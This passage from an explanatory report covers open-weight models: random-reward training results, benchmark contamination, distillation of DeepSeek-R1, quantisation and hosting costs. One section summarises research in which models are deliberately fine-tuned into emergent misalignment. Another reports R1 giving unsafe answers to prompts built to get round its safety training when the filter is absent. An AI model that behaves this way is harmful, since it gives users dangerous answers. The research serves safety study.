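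Two further experiments narrowed down the cause. In the first, Mao and colleagues trained the version from the end of the main stage and the one from just after the switch on identical answers with identical coin tosses. The later version gained more on both sets of answers (13.7 points against 2.9 on one, 4.5 against 0.6 on the other), so the difference must lie in the models and not in which answers happened to receive a point. In the second, they replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens. A later version of Olmo 2 still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but stayed between 14.5% and 23% without it. The 68.5% came from the best of 32 runs, so it shows what is possible more than what is typical.

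Mao's team thinks random rewards sometimes help a model use abilities it has but rarely applies, but acknowledges that the model may only be learning to present its answers more reliably. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, treats the earlier dispute over clipping, contamination and model strength as unresolved, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

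### One model family and many papers

The finding about random rewards mattered because so many researchers were using Qwen. Shao and colleagues cite ten papers on reinforcement learning whose conclusions came mainly from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They tried the methods from two of these papers on other models. One method trains a model on its own most common answers to the test questions, and the other trains it on a single worked example. Both methods produced large gains on Qwen but, with few exceptions, little or no gain on other models.

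Those papers may have measured Qwen accurately, but they wrongly assumed that other models would respond in the same way. Qwen is convenient because it is free, good at mathematics and small enough to retrain cheaply, and each new paper that uses it gives the next team another reason to use it for comparison. Most new derivatives also start from Qwen, as Lambert and Brand found, so a flaw in it can affect a large part of the field. Switching to the newer Qwen3 doesn't solve the problem, because Wu and colleagues and Yan and colleagues both found signs of the same contamination in it.

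Open weights also allowed others to find the mistake. Researchers might have given partial questions to a closed model through a paid service, but they could not have retrained it with coin-toss rewards, turned off clipping or replaced individual layers. Because each team had the same files as the one before, it could check that team's claims directly. The revised summary of *Spurious Rewards*, from February 2026, is firmer about Qwen than the original. It warns that large gains can come from random rewards "that do not reflect genuine capability improvements", and advises researchers to test their methods on several model families.

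Alibaba also benefited. University researchers spent their own time and money finding out that its models had memorised answers to a standard test, and where some of those answers seem to be stored. Two of Yan's co-authors work at Alibaba, and one of Chen's works at a research arm of the company in the United States. The findings are embarrassing for a developer that advertises its test scores, but they could help it clean the data for its next model.

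### Models made to misbehave

Safety researchers need weights so that they can deliberately create a fault and study it. One such fault is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on harmful material about one subject starts to give harmful answers about unrelated ones. This matters to anyone who adapts a model, because a small amount of bad data could affect its answers on other subjects.

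*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares three fine-tuned models, one each for medicine, finance and sport. Each model answered 168 questions from outside its own subject eight times, giving 1,344 answers per model. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the sports model 27.3% and the finance model 34.5%. Most answers were acceptable, so someone who tried only a few questions could miss the fault.

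A second test measured whether the three models had changed in the same direction. For pairs of prewritten answers, one misaligned and one not, it calculated how much fine-tuning had raised the probability of the misaligned answer relative to the other. Anyone with the weights from before and after fine-tuning can do this, because they can work out the probability that each version assigns to a given text. On ten pairs held back for checking, all three models had shifted towards the misaligned answer in nine, and by almost the same average amount (0.290 for medicine and sport, and 0.296 for finance).

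Although the medical model had written the answers in these pairs, the other two came to favour them as much as it did. This fits a common cause, but there were only ten pairs, and three models could learn the same preference through different internal mechanisms. To show that they share a mechanism, researchers would have to alter the same internal parts in each model and see the misbehaviour weaken in all three, much as Yan's team did with memorised answers in Qwen.

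### Missing data and scarce chips

Researchers can rarely tell from weights alone where a model's behaviour came from. Alibaba has not published Qwen's training text, so Wu and colleagues had to infer from the model's answers that the text included MATH-500. They suspect that Alibaba's software collected the problems from GitHub, a code-sharing site where people post test questions with their solutions, but outsiders cannot confirm this. They also cannot tell how many copies the training text contained, or whether anyone tried to filter them out.

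Researchers can search Olmo's published training text for a test question. They can also look up what the Allen Institute added at the point when random rewards began to work, and Mao's results give them a reason to do so. Shao and colleagues, some of whom work at the Allen Institute, said they hoped Olmo's open data would help others trace where such reasoning habits come from.

An even more direct method is to contaminate a model deliberately. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* describes models pretrained with and without leaked test questions. After another 25 billion tokens of clean text, the leak's effect on test scores had almost vanished. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then brought it back, though neither used leaked material. Researchers who test only the base model could therefore wrongly conclude that it is clean. Reinforcement learning also raised scores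 on similar tests that had not leaked, which makes it harder to separate memory from skill. This experiment requires control over pretraining, so nobody could run it on a finished Qwen model.

Computing power is the other limit, though the experiments on Qwen were cheap. Chen's team used 128 questions per training step, with 16 answers each and a typical limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, which makes at most 8.4 million tokens per step. Generating each token and training on it takes about 8 operations per parameter, so 300 steps on a 7-billion-parameter model need roughly 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations. At the cost per operation of training Olmo 3, this is about $260. The actual cost would be several times higher because chips are inefficient at generating text one token at a time. By the same method, the main pretraining stage of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 would cost about $300,000.

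The low price matters because single runs are unreliable. Mao and colleagues repeated some experiments 16 or 32 times, and half the runs averaged in their most striking result showed little of the effect. A university group can afford that many repeats on a 7-billion-parameter model. Some teams still need outside help. Chen and colleagues thank the company Buzz High Performance Computing for providing their computing power.

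Large models are much harder to study this way. A common training set-up uses about 16 bytes of memory per parameter to hold the weights, the adjustments and a record of earlier adjustments. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs 112 GB, which fits on two H100 chips. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion, needs about 10,700 GB, or 135 chips, which would cost $270 an hour at an hourly price of $2 per chip. Researchers can save memory by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on, as Mao's team did with Olmo 2, but they would still need enough chips to hold all of R1's weights.

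Academics therefore do most of this work on small models and have to guess whether the results apply to large ones. One reason to doubt that they do is that Shao and colleagues found smaller models benefited less from random rewards, possibly because they retain less from pretraining. If that trend holds at larger sizes, the largest open models could be the most prone to misleading gains, but few universities have the chips to test this.

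## Distilled and compressed copies: DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under the permissive MIT licence. Most companies, hobbyists and university groups lack the chips to run a model that large, but DeepSeek also published six smaller versions, and outsiders added others within days.

Some of these copies are smaller models distilled from R1, and others are quantised versions of R1 itself.

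### How DeepSeek distilled R1

DeepSeek first built a model worth imitating by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model it had already pretrained, and rewarding correct answers to problems in mathematics, coding and logic. The first result, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a 30-question American mathematics competition for strong school students. R1-Zero wrote long chains of reasoning, checking its work and trying other approaches, but they mixed English with Chinese and were hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek therefore alternated reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on more readable examples.

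DeepSeek also used those examples for distillation. According to the company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek had an intermediate version of R1 answer each problem several times and kept only correct answers that were easy to read. This produced about 600,000 examples. Another 200,000 or so, on subjects such as writing and translation, came mostly from the older DeepSeek-V3 and its training data. The full set has 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or 4.3 billion tokens in total. Three quarters of the examples are about mathematics or code.

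DeepSeek then fine-tuned six models on this set: four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and two of Meta's Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion. During fine-tuning, the smaller model (the student) predicts each token of an answer written by the larger one (the teacher). The software calculates a penalty, called the loss, from the probability that the student gave to the token the teacher actually wrote:

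Loss = −ln(probability of the teacher's token)

A probability of 20% gives a loss of 1.61, and a probability of 60% gives 0.51. The software adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss, then moves on to more text. After two or three passes through the examples, the student writes long answers in which it checks its work. DeepSeek expected reinforcement learning to improve the six models further but left that step to other researchers.

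In an older form of distillation, the student also learns the probabilities that the teacher gave to tokens it did not output. Anyone with the teacher's weights can calculate these probabilities. DeepSeek's method needs only the text of the teacher's answers, so it also works on closed models. US security agencies have accused Chinese companies of using it on closed American models.

### Discovery costs more than imitation

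DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could reach the same level without distillation. It trained Qwen2.5-32B, the base of one of its distilled models, at length with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B after reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
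| Qwen2.5-32B distilled from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| R1 itself | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

The distilled model did better than the one trained with reinforcement learning on every test, by 25.6 points on AIME. It probably also took less computation to train. The reinforcement learning ran for more than 10,000 steps with 512 answers per step, so the model wrote and learned from over five million answers. If these were as long on average as DeepSeek's distillation examples, reinforcement learning needed about three to four times as many operations as distillation.

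The AIME result holds up fairly well in outside tests. Hugging Face measured 69.7% for the distilled 32-billion-parameter model, and researchers at the telecoms company China Unicom measured 69.6%. The 70-billion-parameter Llama version scored 63.0% in Hugging Face's test, below the 70.0% that DeepSeek reported. The reinforcement learning side of the comparison is weaker evidence because it consists of one run with settings that DeepSeek chose, and a better method might narrow the gap.

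DeepSeek's other experiments suggest that model size affects how well reinforcement learning works. Its early attempts on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters did not meaningfully improve AIME scores, because the models repeated themselves as their answers grew longer. A later attempt with an older 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 22.3%, well below the 55.5% that DeepSeek reports for its distilled model of the same size.

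The costs also differ greatly. DeepSeek's figures assume that each chip rents for $2 an hour, and the last row is an estimate that assumes the same cost per operation as training Olmo 3.

| Step | Cost of computation |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning examples | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | $82,000 |
| Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on the examples | about $3,000 to $4,600 |

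The first three rows total $294,000, excluding salaries, trial runs on a smaller model and the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3-Base. Someone has to pay for all of this before others can imitate the result. After that, a company with a 32-billion-parameter model can get most of R1's reasoning ability for a few thousand dollars, plus the cost of the examples. Such a company would do better to wait for a stronger open model than to pay for its own reinforcement learning.

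Distillation leaves the cost of discovery to developers that can afford very large models, and under the MIT licence they cannot charge those who distil their work. They still keep a lead, since the distilled model scored below R1 on all four tests. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is economical but that further advances may still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek says it published the small models to give more people access while using less energy, and to help researchers (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*). In May 2025 it updated R1 and distilled the new version into an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. This small model performs about as well as Alibaba's 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, according to *DeepSeek-R1-0528*, Unsloth's guide to running the new version.

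### Open-R1 and the missing examples

DeepSeek released the weights of R1 and the distilled models but only samples of the 800,000 examples. Anyone who wanted to distil R1 into a different model had to generate the answers again. Hugging Face started the Open-R1 project in January 2025 to rebuild this data and the training code, which DeepSeek had also not released.

Hugging Face's *Open R1* progress report (February 2025) describes how the team used 512 H100 chips to run R1 on 400,000 mathematics problems, generating two answers to each. A program compared the final answers with the known solutions, and at least one answer passed for 55% of the problems. Some correct answers had failed only because of their format, so the team used one of Meta's Llama models to recheck part of the rejected material, which recovered another 28,000 problems. The published set covers 220,000 problems.

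At the Hugging Face team's best speed of 25 answers per chip-hour, 800,000 answers take 32,000 chip-hours, or $64,000 at $2 an hour. DeepSeek reports using only 5,000 chip-hours for its own examples, partly because it reused some older data and probably also because it ran its model more efficiently. Hugging Face had to spend this money only because DeepSeek kept its examples private, but other developers can now download Hugging Face's set for free.

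Hugging Face fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the data and announced that it matched DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size, though the test results were less clear. On AIME 2024, the new model scored 36.7% (11 of 30 questions) and DeepSeek's scored 43.3% (13 of 30). Both scored 40% on problems from AIME 2025, which was held after R1's release, so neither could have memorised those answers from R1's training.

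A reader pointed out that DeepSeek had reported 55.5% for its model on AIME 2024, not 43.3%. Hugging Face later tested the model with 64 answers per question and got 50.8%. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so a gap of a few points between two models can easily be due to chance.

Better evidence was available by May 2025. *Open R1*, Hugging Face's code page for the project, presents 350,000 checked answers in mathematics, coding and science, and a new 7-billion-parameter model trained on them. This model scored slightly higher than DeepSeek's on AIME 2024 (52.7% against 51.3%), GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, but lower on MATH-500 (89.0% against 93.5%). Hugging Face used fewer than half as many examples as DeepSeek but made five passes through them instead of two or three, so the total amount of training was similar.

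The team also collected 100,000 of R1's solutions to programming-contest problems. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on them did better than R1 on problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. A distilled model can therefore outperform the original in a narrow field, although DeepSeek's general-purpose distilled models did not.

Imitation may need far fewer examples than either company used. Hugging Face's February report describes two small sets from other researchers, of 1,000 and 817 questions, that also produced strong results in mathematics. The team that built the smaller set thinks a well-pretrained model already has the knowledge and needs only a few good demonstrations of how to use it. If so, much of a distilled model's value comes from the company that paid to pretrain the student, usually Alibaba in these cases.

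Open-R1's first goal was to copy the distilled models, and the project's page marks only that goal as complete. The other two were to repeat the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero and then to take a base model through the whole training process. Hugging Face published reinforcement learning code that others can use on small models, but this falls far short of repeating DeepSeek's run on a model with 671 billion parameters.

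### Perplexity changes R1's answers

Perplexity, an American company that runs an AI search engine, wanted to keep R1 at full size but change what it said about China. On topics that the Chinese government censors, R1 often avoided the question or repeated the official position. The technology news site eWeek reports that when asked how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price, R1 made no financial forecast and restated China's claim to Taiwan, while Perplexity's version discussed possible export bans, tariffs and cyberattacks.

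The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* describes how Perplexity retrained the model. Perplexity's experts listed about 300 censored topics, and the company built software to recognise questions about them in several languages. It used the software to pick out 40,000 user prompts, paired them with factual answers, and trained R1 further on the pairs.

Perplexity published the result as an open-weight model in February 2025. Its model card, *R1 1776*, describes a test in which human reviewers and other language models looked for evasive answers to more than 1,000 sensitive questions. It also reports that the new version reasons as well as the original. Both tests are Perplexity's own, and it chose which topics counted as censored, so the findings are better evidence that it changed R1's behaviour than that the new answers are unbiased.

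Few other users have enough chips to retrain a very large model, as Perplexity did. Outsiders have since built on its work, and the model card lists eleven fine-tuned versions and twelve quantised ones.

### How quantisation works

Many organisations wanted to run R1 on their own machines. *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a study from China Unicom, gives two reasons: DeepSeek's service was often overloaded, and hospitals, banks and government offices may have to keep their data in-house. At 8 bits per weight, R1 takes up about 670 GB, but a server with eight 80 GB chips has only 640 GB of memory. Quantising it to fewer bits per weight can make it fit without retraining.

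The software divides the weights into small groups and finds a scale factor for each group. It divides every weight by the scale, rounds the result to a whole number, and stores only that number and the shared scale:

Stored number = round(weight ÷ scale)

Restored weight = stored number × scale

Suppose a group contains four weights, the largest of which is 0.70 in size. The software can use whole numbers from −7 to 7, which fit in 4 bits, so the scale is 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.10.

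| Original weight | Divided by the scale | Stored number | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 4.2 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| −0.13 | −1.3 | −1 | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.07 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| −0.70 | −7.0 | −7 | −0.70 | 0.00 |

Real groups are larger, so the scale adds little. If 32 weights share a 16-bit scale, each weight takes up 4.5 bits in total.

Errors grow quickly as the number of bits falls. If the software can store only −1, 0 and 1, the scale becomes 0.70 and the four weights come back as 0.70, 0, 0 and −0.70. The first has changed by two thirds, and the next two have been rounded to zero. A choice between three values carries log₂3 ≈ 1.58 bits of information, hence the "1.58" in the name of Unsloth's smallest version of R1.

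An unusually large weight makes the others less accurate, even at 4 bits. If the last weight in the table were −7.0, the scale would be 1.0 and the other three would all round to zero. Good compression software therefore identifies the weights that affect the output most and stores them more precisely. It can find them by running the model on sample text and comparing the output before and after rounding.

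### Unsloth's 131 GB version

On 27 January 2025, Unsloth published a version of R1 that takes up 131 GB, compared with about 720 GB for the original files. *Run DeepSeek R1 Dynamic 1.58-bit* (Daniel and Michael Han, 2025) explains that Unsloth compressed some parts of the model much more than others.

R1 is a mixture of experts with 37 billion active parameters, and about 88% of its weights are in experts that process only some of the tokens. Unsloth reduced most of these expert weights to around 1.58 bits each. It kept 4 or 6 bits for the parts that every token passes through, such as the first three layers and the attention weights, because these parts are small and errors in them affect every answer. Inside each expert, one set of weights scales down large numbers produced by the two sets before it. This set is especially sensitive to rounding, so Unsloth also stored it more precisely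 in the first few layers that have experts.

To compare this with uniform compression, the Hans asked each version to write the game Flappy Bird in Python. They gave each version three attempts and scored the results on ten criteria, such as whether the program ran and whether the pipes had random colours.

| Mixed compression: size | Score out of 10 | Uniform compression: size | Score out of 10 |
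|---|---|---|---|
| 131 GB | 6.92 | 133 GB | 0 |
| 158 GB | 9.08 | 149 GB | 1.67 |
| 183 GB | 9.17 | 175 GB | 6.17 |

The uniformly compressed model, at 133 GB, repeated the same few words endlessly. The mixed version, at nearly the same size, wrote a recognisable game, so the choice of which weights to compress less made a large difference.

However, the test was small, and the Hans were judging their own work. The 131 GB version also got about one token in 8,000 wrong. Unsloth's *DeepSeek-R1 Dynamic 1.58-bit* includes programs that failed because of a single stray symbol or name, which the Hans had to remove by hand. A programmer can fix such an error quickly, but someone who cannot program would have a game that does not start.

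Unsloth's files run on llama.cpp, a free program for using language models on ordinary computers. It can split a model between a graphics card and the computer's main memory. The Hans give a rule for how many of R1's 61 layers fit on the card:

Layers on the card = (card memory ÷ file size) × 61 − 4

A good gaming graphics card with 24 GB of memory holds 7 layers of the 131 GB version, leaving the other 54 to the much slower main processor. The model will run with as little as 20 GB of main memory and no graphics card, but very slowly. The Hans recommend at least 80 GB of memory in total.

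For a fast response, all the model's layers should fit on data-centre chips. Two H100s can hold the 131 GB version and produce 14 tokens a second for one user, or 140 a second across many users. At $2 per chip-hour, a million tokens cost about $79 with one user and $8 with many.

Apple's computers are an alternative because their processor and graphics chip share one large memory. Willison (2025), in *Run DeepSeek R1 or V3 with MLX Distributed*, says a 4-bit version of R1 needs 450 GB of memory. Three Mac Studios with 192 GB each would be enough and would cost $16,797 in total.

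People who run R1 themselves also lose a safeguard, because the filter that screens questions and answers on DeepSeek's service is not part of the weights. In the company's tests with prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time without the filter and 4.3% with it. DeepSeek advises companies that run open models to install a similar filter.

### How much quality is lost

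Zhao and colleagues tested the full R1 at several levels of compression on nine sets of questions in mathematics, programming, science and general knowledge. They also built their own mixed version using the same approach as Unsloth.

| Version of R1 | Size | Average bits per weight | Average score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, through DeepSeek's service | about 670 GB | 8 | 85.82 | – |
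| 4-bit, llama.cpp | 377 GB | 4.82 | 85.24 | 0.68% |
| 3-bit, llama.cpp | 298 GB | 3.81 | 84.28 | 1.80% |
| Mixed 3-bit, China Unicom | 281 GB | 3.59 | 85.53 | 0.34% |
| Mixed 2-bit, Unsloth | 212 GB | 2.70 | 85.02 | 0.94% |

Unsloth's version scored less than 1% below the original at under a third of its size. It also beat the standard 3-bit version, which is 86 GB larger. The differences between the best versions are too small to rank them, since AIME scores varied by several points between attempts. Zhao's team did not test the 131 GB version, so the evidence for it still comes mostly from the Flappy Bird test.

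Standard 2-bit compression did much more damage. The team tried it on two versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has the same design as R1, and average scores fell by 8.9% on one and 14.7% on the other. The first version's score on AIME 2024 dropped from 38.3% to 15.4%. This comparison is less direct because Unsloth's method and the standard one were applied to different models, but the result agrees with Unsloth's own test.

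The distilled 32-billion-parameter model lost nothing measurable at 4 bits and 0.7% at 3 bits. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) also found 4-bit weights nearly harmless in distilled Qwen models, but it classed 3-bit weights as risky, with losses of 3% or more. One likely reason for the difference is that llama.cpp's "3-bit" format keeps some weights at higher precision, averaging 3.81 bits in the full R1. The 2025 study also included much smaller models, the smallest of which lost 1.4 points even at 4 bits.

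The distilled model takes up about 64 GB at 16 bits and scored 79.9 on the same nine sets of questions. Unsloth's compressed 212 GB version of R1 scored 85.0, so a user with enough memory gets better answers from it. On a single graphics card with 24 GB of memory, a 4-bit distilled model is the practical option.

### Models that start at 4 bits

Since R1, some developers have begun compressing their models themselves. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to run with most of its weights at about 4 bits, and Nvidia did most of Nemotron 3 Super's pretraining in a 4-bit format.

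One common method, quantisation-aware training, rounds the weights each time the model processes text but applies corrections to a more precise copy. When rounding causes mistakes, the corrections push the weights towards values that still work when rounded. A company that compresses a finished model cannot do this without training it again, which Zhao and colleagues consider impractical for very large models. The original developer is training the model anyway, so the extra cost is much lower.

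Developers who release a 4-bit version of their own model can serve more customers with the same chips, because it needs less memory. They can also publish test scores for the exact files that people will download, and do not have to worry that someone else's poor conversion will damage the model's reputation.

This leaves less for outside compressors to save. Unsloth cut R1's size by 82%. Its later version of Moonshot's trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6 takes up 340 GB, Unsloth reports on the model's page. A trillion weights at 4 bits would need 500 GB, so this version is only about a third smaller than a 4-bit original. Getting there also means going below 4 bits, where careless compression does the most harm. Even 340 GB is too much for nearly all personal computers.

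Outsiders still convert models for different programs and chips, and also repair them. The Hans found that DeepSeek had used the same token to mark the end of an answer and to fill empty space in the training data. Anyone who fine-tuned R1 or its distilled versions with this setting could end up with a model that never stopped writing. Unsloth corrected the error in its own copies, and its *DeepSeek V3.1 GGUF* includes similar fixes for a later model.

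### Who earns from the copies

Nobody had to pay DeepSeek to make these copies, and DeepSeek did not have to pay Alibaba or Meta for the models it used as students, though the two distilled Llama models remain subject to Meta's licence. DeepSeek gained wider use of its work, including by organisations whose requests its overloaded service could not have handled or that would not have sent it their data.

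Much of the other work was free. Unsloth gave its files away and asked readers only to recommend the project and follow it online. Pages such as Unsloth's *DeepSeek R1* also advertise the company's fine-tuning software next to the download, which brings it publicity. To make its smallest files, Unsloth used llama.cpp and measurements of which weights matter most, published by an uploader known as Bartowski. The Hans credit both. China Unicom's engineers then adopted mixed compression and released their own version of R1, which also runs on a server with Huawei's chips.

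Hugging Face paid for the computation behind Open-R1, a project that brings more data and visitors to its site, but it also had unpaid help. Readers questioned the totals in its February report and found answers that the checking program had misread. Developers of SGLang, a free program for running models, wrote that they had already spent more than a week connecting SGLang to Open-R1.

Hardware companies earn money most directly from private copies, although investors at first expected R1 to hurt chip makers. Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value in one day after R1's release, according to The Decoder, because R1 seemed to show that AI needed fewer chips. But a cheap or free model also gives more people a reason to buy hardware, such as the three Mac Studios in Willison's example.

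Companies can also charge for access to a copy. OpenRouter's *R1 1776* lists Perplexity's version on its marketplace, without the search engine that Perplexity's own customers use. Perplexity paid for the retraining, but any host can download the same weights and compete with it on price.

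## Companies that run other firms' models: gpt-oss-120b

When several hosts download the same free weights, none of them can charge much for the model itself. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is a good example because twenty hosts sell access to it, including the start-ups Fireworks, Baseten and DeepInfra, the chip designers Groq, Cerebras and SambaNova, and the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets hosts do this without paying OpenAI, whereas Moonshot wants a share of what large hosts earn from Kimi K3.

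### What hosts pay for and what they sell

OpenAI reports that the training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, which would cost about $4.2 million at $2 an hour. Hosts avoid this expense and the cost of the research that came before it. They pay for chips, electricity, buildings and engineers. Nagle and Yue (2025) explain in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* that much of the engineering goes into software that gets more tokens out of each chip, which hosts often build on free programs such as vLLM.

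According to *Who Sells AI Inference, Explained* (Sean, 2026), customers pay either per token or for chips that the host reserves for them. With per-token billing, many customers share the same machines, and the host loses money when the machines sit idle. Customers who reserve chips pay for the idle time themselves.

A host may not own the chips it runs models on. Sacra, a research firm that estimates the finances of private companies, says Together has traditionally rented its chips from cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Lambda, though it increasingly uses its own data centres. CoreWeave also sells gpt-oss-120b by the token, so a host can compete with its supplier.

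Customers could also run the model themselves. For *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, Kulp (2026) interviewed executives who were considering open models. Their companies first have to choose a model, decide where to run it and test it on their own tasks, and they may need to fine-tune it. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute told Kulp that open models appeal most to regulated businesses that need to keep data on their own machines, and to companies with enough traffic to care about the cost of each request. A host does most of the work of running the model, but its customers still have to test it.

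### Twenty prices for one model

Four hosts were selling access to gpt-oss-120b when Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests models and hosts, reviewed it the day after its release. Their median price was $0.15 per million input tokens (the text the customer sends) and $0.69 per million output tokens (the text the model writes). OpenAI charged about seven times as much, $1.10 and $4.40, for o4-mini, a closed model that was slightly more accurate in OpenAI's own tests.

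The typical price has hardly changed since. Artificial Analysis now gives it as $0.15 for input and $0.60 for output, but the cheapest hosts charge far less. CoreWeave charges $0.03 and $0.17.

The table shows nine of the services in Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (high) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern*. The price is for a mix of 70% input tokens that the host has recently processed, 20% new input tokens and 10% output tokens. Accuracy is a percentage of the model's score when Artificial Analysis ran the weights itself.

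| Host | Price per million tokens | Output tokens per second | Seconds for a 500-token answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | $0.04 | 33 | 77 | 98% |
| DeepInfra (standard) | $0.05 | 45 | 56 | 97% |
| Novita | $0.07 | 89 | 29 | 91% |
| Google Vertex | $0.12 | 423 | 6.3 | 72% |
| Amazon Bedrock | $0.12–0.39 | 105 | 25 | 101% |
| Groq | $0.12–0.39 | 478 | 5.9 | 86% |
| SambaNova | $0.12–0.39 | 710 | 4.9 | 98% |
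| Cerebras | $0.12–0.39 | 1,851 | 1.8 | 87% |
| Cloudflare | $0.39 | 118 | 22 | 70% |

Cerebras runs gpt-oss-120b 56 times as fast as CoreWeave. A reply that takes two seconds on Cerebras takes more than a minute on CoreWeave, including the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. The difference matters to a programmer waiting for code, but probably not to a company that sorts a million old documents overnight.

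Cloudflare charges the most for gpt-oss-120b, yet it is slower than Google and less accurate than any other host that Artificial Analysis scored. If customers compared hosts closely, Cloudflare would struggle to sell the model at that price. Some may pay it because they already use the company's other services.

### Why prices and speeds differ

Hosts cut costs by batching, which means processing many users' requests together so that they share each fetch of the weights from memory. On H100 chips, raising the number of simultaneous requests from about 6 to about 32 cuts the cost of a million tokens from 12.3 cents to 5.1 cents, according to SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120B · Performance per Dollar*.

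The disadvantage is that each user gets tokens more slowly. On Nvidia's newer B200 chip, a million tokens costs 1.1 cents if each user receives 50 a second, 2.1 cents at 155 a second and 7.6 cents at 330 a second, according to SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120B — B200 vs GB200 NVL72 Performance per Dollar*. This is probably one reason the two cheapest hosts in the table are also the slowest.

The choice of chip also matters, but a chip's hourly cost is a poor guide to its cost per token. Owning AMD's MI300X costs $0.95 an hour, against $1.73 for a B200. But SemiAnalysis found that when each user receives 83 tokens a second, a million tokens costs 4.8 cents on the MI300X and 1.3 cents on the B200. AMD's newer MI355X roughly matches the B200 at 50 tokens a second per user.

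Cerebras, SambaNova and Groq, the three fastest hosts, run the model on chips of their own design. Cerebras and Groq keep the weights in memory on the chip, which removes most of the delay in fetching them. This memory takes up a lot of space, so a large model needs a lot of expensive hardware.

Caching saves work when customers send the same text repeatedly, as when a coding assistant sends an entire conversation and several files with each request. The host can store its calculations for text it has already processed and charge less for reusing them. At the typical price and the mix of tokens in the table, a million tokens would cost 19.5 cents with no discount for stored text and 14.3 cents with a 50% discount.

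The number format also matters because the B200, unlike the H100, can calculate directly with 4-bit numbers, the format of most of gpt-oss's weights. Hosts can also compress the remaining weights or the stored calculations to serve more users at once on each chip, though this may reduce accuracy.

### The cost of a million tokens

SemiAnalysis' *Cheapest GPU for gpt-oss-120b* gives enough detail to work out a host's costs. In its test, each request had about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, and each user received 50 tokens a second. One B200 processed 44,489 tokens a second, input and output combined. About a ninth of these were output, so the chip served roughly 100 users at once.

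That rate comes to 160 million tokens an hour. *The Real Cost of AI Inference in 2026*, a guide on the company blog of GPU.net, puts the on-demand rent for a B200 at $4.99 to $6.02 an hour in early 2026. At the lower rent:

Cost per million tokens = $4.99 ÷ 160 = $0.031

With eight input tokens for every output token, the typical market price works out as:

Price per million tokens = (8 × $0.15 + 1 × $0.60) ÷ 9 = $0.20

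The host would then keep 84% of its revenue after paying for the chip. But this assumes customers use the chip's full capacity day and night. If they use only half, the rent stays the same and the cost of each token doubles.

The next table shows the margin at different levels of use for a host that rents a B200 at $4.99 an hour and for a company that owns one, at a cost of $1.73 an hour by SemiAnalysis's estimate. It also includes CoreWeave's price of $0.046 for the same mix of tokens.

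| Share of capacity sold | Cost, rented chip | Margin at $0.20 | Margin at $0.046 | Cost, owned chip | Margin at $0.046 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.031 | 84% | 32% | $0.011 | 76% |
| 50% | $0.062 | 69% | Loss | $0.022 | 53% |
| 25% | $0.125 | 38% | Loss | $0.043 | 5% |
| 10% | $0.312 | Loss | Loss | $0.108 | Loss |

A host that rents its chips breaks even at 16% of capacity if it charges the typical price, but at 68% if it charges CoreWeave's lower price. A host that owns its chips breaks even at 24% when charging CoreWeave's price. CoreWeave can therefore make money at a price that would make many of the companies that rent from it lose money.

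Hosts struggle to keep chips busy because demand varies through the day and customers expect quick responses even at peak times. A large host can serve customers with different busy periods and move chips between models, while a small one has to keep at least one copy of each model ready even when hardly anyone is using it. Price competition therefore favours hosts that already have many customers.

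These margins are higher than a real business would earn, because they leave out the costs of salaries, sales, networking and failed requests. SemiAnalysis also ran its tests on a steady stream of similar requests, which is easier to handle than real traffic.

Cerebrium's *LLM Inference Cost at Scale* gives a much higher figure. Cerebrium, which rents out chips, needed 42 H100s to process 12 million tokens a minute with gpt-oss-120b. At its own rental prices, this costs $2.44 a minute, or 20 cents per million tokens. A customer who rented those chips would have to keep them fully occupied to pay about what the typical host charges. Cerebrium's mix of input and output may differ from SemiAnalysis's, but its test helps explain why so many companies pay a host for a model they could download for free.

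### Different scores from the same weights

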